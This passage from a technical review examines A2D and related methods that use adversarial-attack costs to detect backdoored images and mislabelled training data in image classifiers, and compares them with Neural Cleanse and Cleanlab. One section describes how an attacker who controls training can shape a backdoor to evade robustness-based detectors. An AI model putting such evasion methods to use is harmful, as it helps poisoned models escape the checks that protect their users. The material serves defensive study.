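*Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses adversarial attacks to isolate backdoored training images. Karayalçin and colleagues cite it as finding that PGD needs substantially more steps to change the label of a backdoored image than of a clean one. In their own work, they found that PGD pushes activations strongly against the trigger direction in the later layers of vision transformers. The extra steps therefore seem to go into reversing the trigger feature, as the hypothesis predicts.

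### Easy to enter, hard to leave

Some detectors of backdoored models rely on the seemingly opposite fact that normal images are unusually easy to move into the target class. As Xue and colleagues describe it, Neural Cleanse calculates for each label the smallest change that makes the model assign that label to images from other classes. If one label needs a much smaller change than the rest, Neural Cleanse treats that change as a trigger.

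Xiang and colleagues run a similar search for every pair of source class s and target label t. They look for the smallest perturbation v such that

f(x + v) = t for at least a share π of the images x in class s.

Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs. For the pair the attacker chose, the trigger is one solution, so the smallest v can't be larger than the trigger. The other pairs have no trigger, so they should need a much larger v.

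These searches look for one perturbation that works on a whole group of images, while A2D concerns the smallest perturbation for a single image. Changing the predicted label of a whole class with one perturbation normally requires a much larger change than doing so for one image. In the four-pixel example, the highest possible score without the trigger is 2.7. A shared perturbation of size ε that gives every normal image the target label must cancel that score, which requires ε = 2.7 / 4 = 0.675 if the trigger unit is absent. With the trigger unit, ε is only about 0.53, because 4ε + 20(ε − 0.5) = 2.7.

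| Change in the four-pixel example | L-infinity size |
|---|---|
| Move the one normal image into the target class | 0.205 |
| Move the triggered image out of it | 0.38 |
| Move every normal image in, with the backdoor | 0.53 |
| Move every normal image in, without the backdoor | 0.675 |

The backdoor reduces the shared change from 0.675 to 0.53, which is consistent with the triggered image still being harder to move than the normal one, at 0.38 against 0.205.

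A backdoor may also bring the boundary closer to individual normal images. *Cassandra* (2020) argues that fitting the poisoned images bends the boundary and shortens the distance into the target class. *Odyssey* (2020) used DeepFool and found that normal images were closer to the boundary, on average, in models where the trigger sends many classes to one label. Zhao and colleagues' CLEVER scores for normal images showed the opposite pattern, but they compared only two models.

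Xue and colleagues detect backdoored images by testing how hard it is to move them out of the target class. They use 300 clean images to compute a universal perturbation, a single small pattern that changes the model's label for most images. They add this pattern to each incoming image and flag the image as backdoored if its label doesn't change.

| Dataset | Backdoored images caught | Normal images flagged |
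|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.6% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR10 | 99.8% | 10.2% |
| GTSRB | 99.9% | 1.2% |

Xue and colleagues explain that a perturbation computed from clean images disturbs the main content of a picture but leaves the trigger mostly intact. Another possible explanation is that the universal perturbation resembles the trigger, in which case it would push normal images into the target class and leave triggered images there. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, found that a backdoored model's adversarial examples have features similar to those of triggered images.

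Attacks computed separately for each image did worse in the same test. In the worst cases, PGD detected 91.5% of backdoored images, the Carlini–Wagner attack 74.4% and DeepFool 65.2%. An attack on a triggered image starts from the target label, so it directly disrupts the trigger, which is the main support for that label. BIM works the same way. Checking whether the label survives therefore works better with a universal perturbation, but step counts could still be a signal, because an attack can succeed and still take unusually long.

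### Triggers that are hard to see

A small trigger limits how robust a triggered image can be, because removing it restores the original label, just as removing an adversarial perturbation does.

A triggered image can't be further from the boundary than the size of the trigger, however strongly the model has learned it, because removing the trigger restores the original prediction. A white patch on a black background has an L-infinity size of 1, so an image with that trigger could still be far from the boundary. If a trigger changes no pixel by more than 8/255, the triggered image is at most about 0.031 from the boundary. If the model's normal images are usually further away than that, the triggered image won't appear unusually robust when the distance is measured exactly. A practical attack may still take a long time to find a change that restores the original prediction.

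A trigger can be hard to see even when it makes large changes to pixel values. For example, WaNet's warping can shift an edge too slightly to notice but still change the pixels along it considerably.

The evidence on faint triggers is mixed. Rajabi and colleagues tested one nearly invisible trigger, L2 inv. On GTSRB, it was the only trigger whose backdoored images had a smaller average noise radius than clean images (0.239 compared with 0.308). The detector's F1-score for this trigger ranged from 0.70 on Flower102 to 0.97 on CIFAR100 with BIM, but fell to 0.12 on GTSRB and 0.03 on Flower102 with HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the model's outputs.

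Karayalçin and colleagues tested several stealthy triggers, including WaNet and one that differs for each image. PGD pushed against the trigger direction for all of them, so the mechanism is not limited to visible patches. On CIFAR100, PGD returned 19% to 29% of the images with stealthy triggers to their original class. But Karayalçin and colleagues ran PGD for a fixed 15 steps on backdoored images and 5 on clean ones, so these experiments do not show how many more steps an attack needs when each trigger is present.

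They also found that attacked images end up in the target class far more often with some backdoors than with others. When they used PGD to attack clean CIFAR100 images, roughly 30% to 40% ended up in the target class of models with a backdoor called BPP, but fewer than 1% did in models with either of two visible triggers. PGD could change each pixel by at most 8/255, which is enough to imitate a faint trigger but not a visible one.

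Stealthy triggers can also stay stable under other kinds of disturbance. *IBD-PSC* (2024) describes a detector that amplifies the model's weights instead of perturbing the input, then checks whether the model's confidence in the label drops. The detector still worked well against BadNets, WaNet and several other attacks with only 100 normal images for calibration. The model also stayed confident on some normal images, which the paper attributes to overfitting.

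### Backdoors built to avoid detection

An attacker who controls training can try to make triggered images less robust. Rajabi and colleagues tested this by giving triggered CIFAR10 training images their true label half the time and the target label otherwise, which lowered the model's confidence in the target label when the trigger was present. For BadNets, the F1-score of their BIM detector fell from 0.77 to 0.16. At a false-positive rate of 15%, this would mean the detector caught about 9% of backdoored images instead of 70%. The trigger still worked on 71% of images, and accuracy on clean images fell by only one percentage point.

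Rajabi and colleagues call this attack impractical because its success rate drops. Whether it is impractical depends on the attacker's aim, since someone who can try several times may accept a 71% success rate. The method was much less effective at hiding the other five triggers, whose F1-scores stayed between 0.69 and 0.93.

They also tried the reverse, using adversarial training to move normal images further from the boundary. At a strength of 0.1, the model's accuracy fell to between 27% and 40%. At 0.01, accuracy stayed at about 80%, but the F1-score for a trigger blended across the whole image dropped from 0.91 to 0.74. This attack assumes the defender keeps a cut-off from before the model was retrained. Setting a new one should help, unless normal and triggered images now lie at similar distances from the boundary.

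Zhao and colleagues did not test A2D against backdoors designed to evade it. They argue that their experiments with adversarial examples show how hard A2D is to bypass. But in those experiments, the attacker could change only the input, and the detector counted steps. Someone who plants a backdoor can also change the model, including the hidden layer that A2D reads.

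## Finding mislabelled examples

A mislabelled image, unlike an adversarial or backdoored one, contains nothing unusual, so a detector has to measure how strongly the model's output supports the recorded label. The distance from that label is zero if the model already predicts another one.

### CLEVER scores of mislabelled images

Zhao and colleagues computed CLEVER scores for mislabelled MNIST images, starting once from the recorded label and once from the predicted label:

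| Label change measured | Normal | Mislabelled, from recorded label | Mislabelled, from predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| To any other label | 0.0069 | 0.0005 | 0.0070 |
| To the second most likely label | 0.0113 | 0.0006 | 0.0091 |
| To the fifth most likely label | 0.0126 | 0.0128 | 0.0110 |
| To the least likely label | 0.0206 | 0.0317 | 0.0279 |

Mislabelled images have an average untargeted score about one-fourteenth of that of normal images when it is measured from the recorded label, but they score about the same as normal images when the predicted label is used. Zhao and colleagues give a p-value of 0.008 for the difference between averages of 0.0069 and 0.0070, but this is probably a mistake, because averages that close should give a high p-value.

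The low score may reflect little more than the model's disagreement with the recorded labels. If 13 of every 14 images scored zero because the model disagreed with their labels, and the rest scored 0.0070, the average would be 0.0005. Such disagreement is likely because Zhao and colleagues took the images from a published list of label errors, and the candidates for that list came from a method that looks for confident disagreement between a model and the recorded labels. Checking for disagreement only requires running the model once, not measuring robustness.

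Robustness could still help to decide which is wrong when the model's prediction differs from the dataset's label. Testing this would require scores for correctly labelled images that the model misclassifies, and the table does not include those scores.

### The A2D score

A2D uses BIM's step count in place of the CLEVER score. Let p be the model's probability for the recorded label c, and let α be the number of steps BIM needs to change the model's current prediction. The score is

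α + p, if the model predicts c,

p + λ/α, if the model predicts another label.

Examples with lower scores are more suspect. The constant λ weights the attack cost in the second case, and Zhao and colleagues used λ = 1.

If the model agrees with a recorded label that is wrong, an attack should need few steps to change the model's prediction, so a low step count is a reason to suspect the label. Adding p mainly separates images with the same step count.

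When a model's prediction differs from the recorded label, either the label or the prediction may be wrong. If the label is wrong, the prediction is probably right, and the image should be as hard to attack as any normal one. If the prediction is wrong, the image has probably only just crossed the decision boundary, and a few attack steps should bring it back. A high step count therefore suggests a label error, and a low one suggests a model error. The attack has to be computed from the predicted label. In a small two-dimensional example in *NoiLIn* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), attacks computed from a wrong label moved points deeper into their true class instead of towards the boundary.

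The mutation tests described earlier support the idea that model errors are fragile, since misclassified images changed label far more often than correctly classified ones. Kindermans and Staats (2022) add less direct evidence in *When adversarial examples are excusable*. They generated images of curves and trained a network to tell whether each curve crossed itself. Because a program drew the curves, it could also compute the true label after any change. About 53% of the network's errors were very close to the point where the true label changes, compared with 6% of images in general, so errors tend to occur on ambiguous images. But these distances are to the true boundary. The network's own boundary was close to nearly every image, since a faint pixel attack cut its accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%.

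Here are the scores for three invented images of a 6:

| Recorded label | Predicted label | p | Steps | Score | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.01 + 1/50 = 0.03 | the recorded label |
| 6 | 0 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 + 1/2 = 0.90 | the model |
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 3 | 3 + 0.70 = 3.70 | both |

A normal image that takes 148 steps would score about 149, so all three images stand out. But the mislabelled third image looks less suspicious than the correctly labelled second one.

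The formula ranks nearly every example where the model disagrees with the recorded label ahead of every example where it agrees. When the model agrees, the attack needs at least one step, so the score is above 1. When the model disagrees, p is at most 0.5, so the score is at most 1 whenever the attack needs two or more steps. A model with 90% accuracy disagrees with about 1,000 of 10,000 labels, so someone checking the top 300 suspects would probably not reach an image like the third. A larger λ would help. With λ = 10, the three scores become 0.21, 5.40 and 3.70, which puts both wrong labels ahead of the correct one.

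To set a cut-off, Zhao and colleagues convert each score into what they call the probability that the label is wrong. Their printed formula gives the share of examples with lower scores, so the inequality must be the wrong way round, because the most suspicious image would get the lowest probability. The corrected formula still gives a rank rather than a probability. Even if every label in the dataset were correct, the most suspicious 1% of images would get values of about 0.99 or more.

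### Comparison with confident learning

Zhao and colleagues compared A2D with Cleanlab, a software package for a method called confident learning. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, describe several versions of the method, which share most of these steps:

1. Get the model's probabilities for every image, usually from a model that did not train on that image.
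2. For each label, average the model's probability for that label over all the images that carry it. This average is the label's threshold.
3. Count an image as a suspected error if its probability for some other label reaches that label's threshold.
4. Use the counts to estimate how many errors there are for each pair of labels, and flag that many images, starting with those whose probabilities least support the recorded label.

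For example, suppose images labelled 6 get an average probability of 0.9 for 6. An image labelled 0 that gets a probability of 0.95 for 6 then counts as a suspected 6.

The comparison used the MNIST and CIFAR10 test sets. Zhao and colleagues first used Cleanlab's rule to set how many suspected mislabelled examples to examine, then chose the number themselves. In a final test, they gave 1,000 CIFAR10 images random wrong labels.

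| Dataset | Suspects examined | Errors found by A2D | Errors found by Cleanlab |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 7 | 7 |
| MNIST | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| CIFAR10 | 184 | 8 | 8 |
| CIFAR10 | 300 | 11 | 10 |
| CIFAR10, 1,000 added errors | 1,000 | 880 | 861 |

The two methods are nearly tied. Zhao and colleagues add that A2D did better within the first 50 suspects. A2D's top suspect on CIFAR10 was a cat labelled as a frog, which Cleanlab ranked 33rd, while Cleanlab's top suspect was a correctly labelled cat. That comparison covers only one image from each list. The lead of 19 images on the added errors is also small enough that another random draw might reverse it.

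A2D is much slower than Cleanlab. It takes 0.39 seconds per MNIST image and 0.92 per CIFAR10 image, while Cleanlab takes 0.011 and 0.046. At those speeds, 50,000 CIFAR10 images would take A2D nearly 13 hours and Cleanlab about 40 minutes. Zhao and colleagues consider this acceptable because nobody needs to clean a dataset in real time.

### What the list of true errors leaves out

The list of real errors in this comparison consists of candidates that Cleanlab proposed and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk confirmed. If A2D finds a wrong label that Cleanlab never proposed, the test counts it as a false alarm. The test can therefore show whether A2D ranks Cleanlab's discoveries higher than Cleanlab does, but not whether A2D finds errors that Cleanlab misses. The true precision of both methods may also be higher than the table shows.

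Such a list could miss most of the wrong labels, as a complete review of one dataset shows. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes a check of all 40,000 test pages in a collection of scanned documents, which found wrong or doubtful labels on 4,719 (11.8%). Confident learning estimated an error rate of only 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on the model. With default settings, Cleanlab found less than a quarter of the bad labels. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) also describes Cleanlab as favouring precision and leaving many wrong labels undetected.

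Flagging every page where the model disagreed with the recorded label found more of the bad labels, but only 23.5% to 38.4% of them. The models agreed with the rest, so most of these errors belong to A2D's first case, which rank near the bottom of the list of suspects when sorted by its score.

The added errors avoid the problem with the list, because Zhao and colleagues knew which labels they had changed. But random errors are easier to find than human ones. Pickler and colleagues compared detectors by letting each one flag as many images as there were wrong labels, then counting the wrong labels it missed. The most consistent detector averages the model's probabilities over all training epochs (passes through the training data) and calculates a logit margin from the averages. If the averages are 0.2 for the recorded label and 0.6 for the most likely other label, the margin is ln(0.6/0.2),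 or about 1.1, in favour of the other label.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Missed by averaged margin | Missed by four versions of confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, random errors | 20% | 7.2% | 9.3% to 23.8% |
| CIFAR10, each class confused with one other | 20% | 6.1% | 23.1% to 33.1% |
| CIFAR10, human errors, fewer | 9.0% | 23.4% | 29.5% to 52.5% |
| CIFAR10, human errors, more | 40.2% | 12.6% | 16.5% to 27.8% |
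| Clothing1M (photographs of clothing) | 38.3% | 28.4% | 33.1% to 41.6% |
| Food-101N (photographs of food) | 18.5% | 35.1% | 44.5% to 66.3% |

The averaged margin beat confident learning in all six rows, and it needs only one training run and no attack. Pickler and colleagues did not test A2D, but their result makes A2D's near tie with Cleanlab less impressive than it was in 2024.

*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) describes another way to separate label errors from model errors. It flags a label only if two models both disagree with it and are both highly confident. This serves the same purpose as A2D's second case but takes less computation, because each model runs only once per image.

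### Step counts during training

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, used PGD step counts to find wrong labels three years before A2D. Several of them had already used these counts to weight training images. They suggested that an image is probably mislabelled if a single step is enough to stop the model predicting its recorded label.

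The experiments trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR10 with 10% to 40% of the labels changed, either at random or from each class to a neighbouring one. They used both normal and adversarial training. For CIFAR10, PGD took up to 10 steps of 0.007 and could change each pixel by at most 0.031. An image that the model already assigned to a label other than its given one got a count of zero steps.

In the adversarially trained networks, images with wrong labels had much lower step counts than images with correct ones. The loss also separated the two groups when the errors were random. When 40% of labels had been changed to a neighbouring class, the two groups' losses overlapped heavily, but their step counts still differed. Zhu and colleagues show this in density plots and do not give detection rates, so their results are hard to compare with those above.

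They also used the counts to correct labels. If an image had a low count and a high loss, they replaced its recorded label with the model's prediction and continued training. Some unusual images with correct labels, such as a deer against a confusing background, also had low counts, so a low count alone is not enough to identify an error.

### Wrong labels that the model has memorised

A network that trains for long enough can learn even the wrong labels in its training data. By the end of normal training, Zhu and colleagues' networks gave the recorded label as often for wrongly labelled images as for correctly labelled ones. With adversarial training, the networks still gave it much less often for the wrongly labelled images.

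A small experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests why adversarial training can stop a network from memorising wrong labels. They trained a network on 23 points in a plane, two of them mislabelled. After normal training, the network predicted the wrong label in a small region around each mislabelled point. Adversarial training also attacks the correctly labelled points nearby, which forces the network to predict the correct label throughout the area around them. As the number of attack steps in training rose from one to four, the mislabelled regions shrank and then disappeared. However, networks trained with some forms of adversarial training can still memorise even completely random labels.

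The main results do not test whether memorised wrong labels are fragile, as the islands suggest and A2D's first case assumes. Zhu and colleagues measured step counts on adversarially trained networks, which had not learned many of the wrong labels. Many of the low counts may therefore be zeros, which only show that the model predicts a different label. On a normally trained network, correctly labelled images can also be very close to the boundary. In Durgule's experiment, the first step changed the prediction for most of them. Finding memorised errors would require smaller steps and a direct comparison between mislabelled and correctly labelled images.

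Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, measured how much other signals weaken. They trained an image model on CIFAR10 with human labels, 39.4% of which were wrong in the sample they checked. After two epochs, the model disagreed with 39.5% of the labels, and its loss separated wrong from right labels with an AUROC of 0.980. After 40 epochs, it disagreed with 0.6%, and the AUROC had fallen to 0.757. At that point, nearly every image would fall into A2D's first case.

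An AUROC of 0.757 means that memorised labels were still less secure than correct ones on average, which is mildly encouraging for A2D. It is less encouraging that, in the model's final features, the nearest other class was the true class for at most 8% of mislabelled images. Memorisation had moved these images away from their true class, so they may no longer be close to its boundary. Attack cost estimates distance in the input space, which neither result measures.

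Li and colleagues found a signal that survives memorisation in the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights:

1. For each image, calculate this gradient for weights in the last four blocks of the network. Take absolute values and divide by their sum. The result is a pattern that shows where the image would change the network.
2. Average the patterns of all the images with the same recorded label.
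3. Find the other label whose average pattern is most similar to the image's own, and recalculate the image's pattern as if it had that label.
4. Flag the image if its new pattern fits the new label better than its old pattern fitted the recorded one.

The gradient for a label y with probability p_y is

∇J = −(1 − p_y)·∇φ,

where φ is the logit of y minus a weighted average of the other logits, with the weights held fixed. As the model memorises the label, 1 − p_y approaches zero and the gradient shrinks. Dividing by the sum cancels this factor, so the pattern remains. In the experiment above, the AUROC was still 0.965 after 40 epochs.

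Confident learning avoids memorisation by training extra models that have not seen the image. Its average AUROC over 11 sets of noisy labels was 0.969, compared with 0.958 for the gradient method, but the difference was not statistically significant. Training the extra models took about 23 minutes, while the gradient method checked 5,000 images in 14 seconds. A2D could also attack a model that had not trained on the image, but this would require extra training.

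Extra models help less when the errors are systematic, because those models can learn the same errors from other images. When Li and colleagues moved 40% of the labels in affected classes to a similar class, confident learning's AUROC was 0.919 on CIFAR10 and 0.691 on CIFAR100, compared with 0.992 and 0.935 for the gradient method. Their comparison did not include attack cost, so it is unclear whether A2D could find such errors.
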